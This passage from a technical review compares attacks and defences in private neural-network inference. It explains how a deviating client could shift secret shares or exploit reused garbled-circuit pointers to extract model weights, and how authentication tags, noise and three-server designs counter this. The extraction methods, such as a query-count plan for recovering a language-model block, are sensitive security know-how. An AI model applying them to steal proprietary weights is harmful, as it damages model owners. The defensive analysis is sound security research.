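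A block with several heads returns the sum of their outputs, which makes the heads hard to separate. If two heads have the same W, no query can distinguish them, so Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the weights of multi-head attention cannot be recovered in general. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) merge such heads and recover the rest. They repeat one vector m times in the sequence and vary m. Each head then contributes a term of the form c·r/(m + r), with its own c and r, and 2H answers are enough to separate the terms of H heads. For 8 heads and vectors of length 128, the attack takes 524,273 queries for 132,096 parameters.

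This works when the answers have 180 digits. With answers rounded to 64-bit floating point, the attack recovered 99 of 100 test models with two heads and vectors of length 3, but only one of 100 with four heads and none with eight. Private inference protocols are much less precise than 64-bit floating point, so this method would almost certainly fail against them on realistic models.

### Whether a deviating client could query one block

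Some protocols already expose part of what happens inside the blocks to an honest client. To save time, they encrypt only the linear layers and let the client compute softmax, activations and normalisation on shuffled hidden values. The attack in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* sends the same prompt many times and lines up the shuffled lists by matching entries that are close in value. This works because random truncation changes the hidden values by only about 2⁻¹⁸ per run. Copying Pythia-70m took 32,768 queries, and copying GPT-2 took about 49,000. The copies were poor at first. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 21.11 for the original GPT-2 and 47.92 for its copy, but at most six minutes of further training brought the copy to 21.15.

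This client follows the protocol but sees more than the answers. The paper rules out changing the hidden values because the semi-honest model forbids it, and notes that changing them would make the attack trivial. A client that deviated from such a protocol could return any vector as the result of a normalisation step, and so choose the input to the next layer.

Other protocols keep every hidden value in secret shares. No published attack appears to have recovered a transformer's weights by deviating from one of these protocols. The attack in *RobPI* changes predictions but does not extract weights. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, notes that existing protocols commonly assume semi-honest parties and resist malicious ones less well. Its example of malicious behavior is a participant that refuses to send data, which stops the run without revealing anything. This does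 not show that a share shift is safe, because a shift lets the run continue to an answer.

We can therefore only infer whether share shifts would give a client access to one block. The client can add any number to a block's input, but it also has to remove the hidden value already there. In a ReLU network, it does this by pushing the value below zero. In a transformer, it might use the normalisation step before each block, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. If the protocol computes the scaling factor as a shared value, the client could make the vector appear very large, which would reduce the factor to almost zero, and then add the vector it wants. It could bring the other blocks' outputs close to zero the same way if they have no biases, since such a block returns zero when its input is zero. The residual connections would then carry the target block's output to the last layer.

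If the service returns logits, the client could read the whole hidden vector from one answer, because a language model's vocabulary is larger than its hidden width. An image classifier with ten classes reveals only ten hidden numbers per query.

The client could recover the block's weights without Shi and Fu's method. The SiLU returns almost zero for very negative inputs and almost the input itself for large positive ones, so the client could set each gate to 0, to 1 or to its raw value by shifting shares before and after the SiLU. With the gates at 0, adding 1 to one hidden unit's result would return that unit's outgoing weights. With 1,024 gates at 1 and the rest at 0, each query would return 1,024 value weights, and setting gates to their raw values would return the gate weights. A Qwen3-0.6B block has 9.4 million weights, so about 9,200 queries would be enough, compared with the 28.5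 million that Shi and Fu used to recover an eighth of the outputs.

This plan could fail for several reasons. Protocols approximate smooth functions over a limited range, and inputs far outside it may produce meaningless outputs instead of zero. Truncation errors would add up across the blocks. If the service returned only tokens, the client would have to measure ties, and at SEEK's rate of 45.8 queries per parameter, one block would take about 430 million queries. The attack also requires the client to hold intermediate shares that it can shift. Some recent systems run the whole transformer under fully homomorphic encryption, and a client that only sends an encrypted input and receives an encrypted answer has no such shares.

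## Protocols that stop a deviating client, and what they leave open

Shifting shares works as an attack because a semi-honest protocol never checks whether the client uses the shares it received. Lehmkuhl and colleagues published their attack together with Muse, the first private inference protocol with such a check. Later protocols keep Muse's basic idea and mainly make it more efficient.

### How a secret key exposes a shift

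A message authentication code is a tag computed from a value and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce the right tag for a different value. In these protocols the server picks a random key α, and the tag of a hidden value x is αx. The client and server hold shares of x, as before, and also shares of αx.

In the example modulo 97, the client's share was 42, the server's was 60 and the hidden value was 5. If the key is 20, the tag is 20·5 = 100, or 3 modulo 97. The client might hold 70 as its share of the tag and the server 30. If the client shifts its share of the value from 42 to 72, the hidden value becomes 35. The right tag for 35 is 20·35 = 700, or 21 modulo 97, but the tag shares still add up to 3. To hide the shift, the client would have to add 20·30, which is 18 modulo 97, to its share of the tag. It doesn't know the key, and each of the 97 possible keys requires a different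 correction, so a guess has a 1 in 97 chance of succeeding.

Real protocols use much larger numbers. Xu and colleagues compute modulo a 44-bit prime, so a guess succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

Tags remain valid through a linear layer without extra work on the key α. Multiplying x and its tag αx by the same weight w gives w·x and its tag α·w·x. A ReLU breaks this relation, so the parties must make a new tag after every ReLU, and this step accounts for most of the overhead of protection.

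### One layer step by step

SIMC 2.0, the protocol of Xu and colleagues, handles a layer as follows (leaving out the bias).

1. The client and server start with shares of the layer's input x and of its tag, which the steps below call d. The client encrypts its two shares and sends them with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the client knows the numbers inside the ciphertexts and reveals nothing else.
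2. The server adds its own shares under encryption and multiplies both x and d by the weights. It also computes α³x − α²d. This equals α²(αx − d), which is zero if d is the true tag of x.
3. The server subtracts fresh random numbers from the three results and returns them. After decryption, the parties hold shares of the output y = w·x, of its tag w·d and of the check value.
4. The parties enter their shares of y into a garbled circuit. The circuit outputs the bits of y and whether y is positive, and the client receives one random label for each output bit.
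5. The server uses these labels to hand out a new tag. For each bit of y it picks a random number τ and encrypts τ under the label for 0 and τ + α under the label for 1. The client can decrypt only one of them. Its number and the server's −τ add up to α times the bit. Both parties multiply by the place value of each bit and add up the results, which gives them shares of αy.
6. ReLU(y) is y multiplied by 1 if y is positive and by 0 otherwise. The parties carry out this multiplication on shares, using random numbers that they prepared in advance, and obtain shares of ReLU(y) and its tag for the next layer.

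With the key 20 and y = 5, which is 101 in binary, step 5 gives 20·4 + 0·2 + 20·1 = 100. That is 3 modulo 97, the same tag as before.

A client can deviate at two places in this cycle. If it shifts its share of y by δ in step 4, the circuit works with y + δ, and step 5 produces the tag α(y + δ), which differs by αδ from the tag αy produced in step 3. If the client instead shifts the ReLU's output before encrypting it for the next layer, that layer's check value is no longer zero. Shifting the output from 5 to 35 makes the check value 20²·(20·35 − 3), which is 22 modulo 97.

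The server makes one check at the end for all layers. It sends the client random multipliers, and each party multiplies its shares of all the differences and check values by them and adds up the results. The client sends its total to the server, which adds its own and releases its share of the answer if the sum is zero. The different powers of α in the formulas keep one kind of tampering from cancelling another. Fang and colleagues work this out for their own protocol, where all the client's changes combine into a polynomial of degree three in the key. Modulo a prime, such a polynomial is zero for at most three keys.

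One check at the end is enough because the client holds only random-looking shares until then. When the client deviates, the check must also fail whatever the hidden values are. SEEK learns a hidden value by testing whether a shift changes the answer, and a check whose result depended on the hidden values would give the client the same yes-or-no information, which cryptographers call a selective failure attack.

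### Leaving the client nothing to shift

A client can shift a share only if it holds one, and two designs avoid giving it any. In one, the server garbles the whole network as a single circuit, and the client receives labels for its own input and evaluates the circuit alone. The client holds only one of the two labels for each wire and cannot produce the other, so it cannot change a value inside the network. At most, it can ask for the labels of a different input, which even the ideal service allows.

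The garbled circuit is very large because it also has to compute the linear layers. Xu and colleagues estimate that one multiplication inside a garbled circuit takes on the order of κ²λ bits, where κ is the length of the numbers and λ is the security parameter. With 44-bit numbers and 128-bit security, this is about 31 kilobytes, so a network with a billion multiplications would need about 31 terabytes per query.

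The other design runs the whole network under fully homomorphic encryption, so the client sends one ciphertext and receives one back. According to *RobPI*, this design protects better against layer-by-layer attacks such as Muse's. But the client holds the decryption key, so the returned ciphertext must reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. Xu and colleagues also require this property, called function privacy, of the encryption in their protocol. These systems also restrict the network. Those in the *RobPI* experiments replace the ReLU with a polynomial such as squaring, and the CIFAR10 network classified under 75% of images correctly.

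A single round does not stop a deviating client if the client computes part of the network itself. *Gecko* (2026) speeds up encrypted inference by having the client run a public encoder, a network anyone can download, and encrypt its output vector. The server evaluates only its private predictor under encryption. A deviating client could skip the encoder and encrypt any vector it liked. If the predictor were a single linear layer with 512 inputs, 513 such vectors would reveal it up to one constant per input, which is as few queries as Muse's share shifts need. *Gecko*'s threat model excludes both chosen vectors and malformed ciphertexts.

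### What protection costs

According to Fang and colleagues, Muse needs about 15 times as much computation and traffic as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it extends. Almost 99% of the traffic comes from the nonlinear layers, where the parties multiply values by the secret key. According to Xu and colleagues' formula, these multiplications take about 190 kilobytes per ReLU with 44-bit numbers, not counting the circuit for the ReLU itself.

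*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique in step 5, which avoids these multiplications by reusing the circuit's labels as encryption keys. In the paper's tests, SIMC used 23 to 29 times less traffic than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. It also outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. It sends about 12 kilobytes per ReLU.

SIMC 2.0 takes the multiplication in step 6 out of the circuit, which lowers the traffic to about 9 kilobytes per ReLU. Xu and colleagues count 161 AND gates, the gates that take the most work, down from 249. That is a reduction of about a third, although they say the change removes about two thirds of the circuit. Most of the time saved is in the linear layers. Homomorphic encryption packs many numbers into one ciphertext, and the slowest operation is rotation, which moves the numbers between positions. For ResNet-50, SIMC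 2.0 needs about 51,000 rotations, compared with two million for SIMC.

CRISP, the protocol of Fang and colleagues, replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing. Before the client has its input, the parties receive keys that each describe half of a function. Later they reveal the hidden value plus a random offset that neither knows, and each evaluates its key on that sum. Their results add up to the ReLU's output. A second pair of keys gives the tag without further messages, so a ReLU on 32-bit numbers takes 8 bytes of traffic in the online phase.

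In the linear layers, CRISP encrypts complex numbers, with the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. With a key of 20, the value 2 becomes 2 + 40i, and multiplying by a weight of 3 gives 6 + 120i. The imaginary part is still 20 times the real part, and the server has multiplied once instead of separately for the value and the tag.

| Network | Protocols compared | Traffic per query | Time per query |
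|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | SIMC and CRISP, online phase | 174 and 49 MB | 8.3 and 4.7 s |
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR10 | SIMC and CRISP, online phase | 2,244 and 136 MB | 34.5 and 22.4 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | SIMC and SIMC 2.0 | 4.3 and 3.0 GB | 118 and 66 s |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR10 | SIMC and SIMC 2.0 | 29.5 and 21.0 GB | 684 and 296 s |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR10 | SIMC and SIMC 2.0 | 64.3 and 46.3 GB | 1,780 and 685 s |

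The first two rows come from Fang and colleagues, who used a local network, and the others from Xu and colleagues, who used a connection to a cloud server. CRISP's headline reduction in traffic, up to 94%, is for the seven-layer network. The time fell by only 35%, because the linear layers take 20.9 of the remaining 22.4 seconds.

Some of CRISP's savings depend on conditions that a company would have to accept. Somebody has to create the function keys, and Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a further two-party protocol with malicious security, but do not say which their offline measurements assume. They also drop a check against selective failure that the earlier function-sharing protocol included. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that the values this attack targets hardly ever occur in a neural network and that a wrong input would spoil later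 tags anyway.

CRISP also computes modulo a power of two instead of a prime, which weakens simple tags. Suppose a client adds 2³¹ to a 32-bit value, which reverses its sign. The tag must then change by α·2³¹, which modulo 2³² is 0 if the key α is even and 2³¹ if it is odd. The client only has to guess whether α is even, so it succeeds half the time. Fang and colleagues adopt a known remedy, which computes the tags with s extra bits and reduces the chance of success to 2⁻ˢ. Their measurements use 32-bit numbers and may therefore leave out the overhead of the extra bits.

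Protocols that stop a deviating client still take more communication and time than the best semi-honest ones. In measurements by Dong and colleagues, one semi-honest run of ResNet-50 took about 2 gigabytes of communication and 1.7 minutes. SIMC 2.0 took 21 gigabytes and nearly 5 minutes, but the comparison is rough because the machines and connections differed. Faster semi-honest techniques are hard to reuse, according to Fang and colleagues. In the comparison protocol of *CrypTFlow2*, for example, nearly every small operation would need its own tag.

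For transformers, the protection available so far requires three servers that do not collude. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the data and the model among the servers, and its protocol stays secure if one of them deviates. It ran 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than two earlier three-party protocols with malicious security, Privformer and Falcon, and used 1.8 to 4.3 times less traffic. It lost at most 2% of the models' accuracy, and its online phase was also faster than that of several semi-honest systems. A client that only sends shares of its input and receives the answer has no hidden values to shift, but the company must trust two outside operators not to pool their shares of its weights.

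Cheng and colleagues call maliciously secure transformer inference between just two parties an open challenge, and most newer two-party protocols have not attempted it. *SecMoE*, from January 2026, for example, guarantees the secrecy of the weights only against a semi-honest client.

### A leak that the tags do not catch

A protocol's security proof covers the protocol as written, so changing a component may remove the guarantee. Fang and colleagues warn of such a case in SIMC.

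In step 5, the client receives two ciphertexts for each bit, and SIMC attaches a pointer bit to each label to show which ciphertext it opens. The server randomly chooses which pointer stands for 0 and which for 1, so the pointer doesn't reveal the hidden bit. An ordinary garbled circuit works only once, so the next query gets new random pointers. Reusable garbled circuits keep the same labels for many inputs, so combining them with SIMC to save work would keep the same pointers too.

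With fixed pointers, a client could decode a ReLU's outputs by comparing runs. Suppose the pointers for a three-bit output are 110 in many runs and 011 in another. A ReLU often returns zero, so the client guesses that 110 stands for 000. The pattern 011 differs from 110 in the first and third positions, so if the guess is right, the output in that run was 101, which is 5. SIMC's circuit outputs both the ReLU's input and its output. The two are equal when the input is positive, so the client can decode the inputs too.

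The client then knows the inputs and outputs of each linear layer after the first, and can solve for the weights by linear regression. A layer with 512 inputs needs at least 513 runs. The client follows the protocol throughout, so the tags match and the server's check passes.

The condition matters because SIMC as published does not reuse its circuits. Other optimisations that Fang and colleagues examine remove the pointer bits, which would make SIMC give wrong results but not leak anything. SIMC 2.0 uses pointers in the same way, so the warning presumably applies to it too.

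Fang and colleagues tested only the last step, the regression that recovers weights from known inputs and outputs. In the experiment described earlier, on one layer of the seven-layer network, its mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. For the leak itself, they rely on reasoning about the protocol. A mean squared error just below 0.0001 also allows a typical error of about 0.01 per weight, which is small for a weight of 0.5 but not for one of 0.02.

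### A malicious client that follows the protocol

*RobPI* also claims security against a malicious client, but by this it means a client who chooses inputs and reads the returned scores without altering any share or ciphertext. This client tries to cause a wrong prediction, for instance to make a face recognition system accept a stranger as an administrator, and does not try to learn the weights.

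The attack makes small changes to an image, starting with broad patterns that cover the whole picture, and keeps each change that lowers the score of the correct class. It made a CIFAR10 network output the attacker's chosen wrong class in 94% of cases, using about 200 queries on average. The two older attacks reached 72% and 74% with about 300. The abstract claims three to eight times fewer queries than earlier attacks, but the saving here is about a third.

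Authentication codes would not stop this client, because every value it sends has the right tag. *RobPI* instead adds random noise to the scores and trains the network to tolerate it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the two highest scores usually differ by more than 0.5, so the noise rarely changes the prediction. But it often hides whether a small change to the image helped the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 8%, or to 37% when any wrong class counted as success.

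In the *RobPI* tests, sending each query three times to average out the noise raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 16%, but the attacker had only 300 queries, so repeating them left fewer for the search. A client allowed more queries would do better. *RobPI* proposes noise that is not centred on zero and reports that this lowered the success rate to 9%. It is unclear why this would work in general, because the attack compares successive answers, and a constant added to both cancels out.

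The same noise would make it very hard to recover weights from queries alone. Averaging noise of 0.1 down to 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹⁶ repetitions of each query, and 10⁻⁹ is still too coarse for the original attack of Carlini and colleagues. The noise would hardly affect a client that trains a copy on the returned labels, since most labels would stay the same.

Noise is also a poor substitute for authentication, because a client that can shift shares could set a neuron's value to 1,000 instead of 1 and read a weight from the answer with an error of only about 0.0001.

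### Whether the protection is worth paying for

For a small model, the check does little to prevent extraction. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a hospital that sends encrypted measurements of four biomarkers to a diagnostic laboratory, which scores them with a linear model. The hospital recovers all four weights and the bias with five queries, to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. Under this encryption the client has no shares to shift, and authentication would not change the queries or the answers.

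Carlini and colleagues conclude from their attack that secure inference will need new techniques to keep trained models secret. Client-malicious security does not meet this need, because the ideal service it is measured against answers every query in their attack. A client can also still train a copy of the model on the answers. At the speed of SIMC 2.0 on ResNet-18, the 250 queries that Jagielski and colleagues used to train a moderately accurate copy of a CIFAR10 model would take about four and a half hours.

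*Gecko* gives a reason to stop deviating clients anyway, although it does not itself defend against them. It treats the returned class probabilities as "an intended API disclosure, not a breach" and requires only that the protocol expose nothing more. On this view, the company decides how much to reveal when it chooses the output interface, and the protocol should enforce that decision. A semi-honest protocol cannot enforce it against a deviating client, who can work out the scores even when the service returns only labels and can read weights even when the service adds noise.

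A limit on the number of queries protects a network better if the protocol also stops clients from deviating. A deviating client using Muse's method could recover a ResNet-18 from logits with about 23,000 queries, by one estimate, so a limit of 100,000 would not stop it. With authenticated shares, the same limit would block the published weight-recovery attacks on all but the smallest networks. A client could still train a copy under that limit, but a copy of a large network would probably be much less accurate than the original, as in the ImageNet experiment with 130,000 queries.

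Protection has also become more efficient since Muse. Chen and Fan wrote in 2022 that client-malicious protocols were closing the efficiency gap, and CRISP has since cut the traffic much further for convolutional networks. There is therefore a good case for protecting a large image classifier with valuable weights, especially if it returns logits, but the case is weak for a small or linear model. For a language model, the protection is hardly practical unless the company accepts using three servers.

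*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests also using secure inference to restrict the inputs a client may send. For example, a protocol could accept only images with a valid signature from a hospital's scanner, which would rule out the artificial inputs that weight recovery needs, even though the server never sees the images. The protocol would also have to prevent deviation, because a client that can shift shares could submit a genuine scan and then replace the values inside the network. A hospital could still send thousands of signed scans and train its own copy on the answers.
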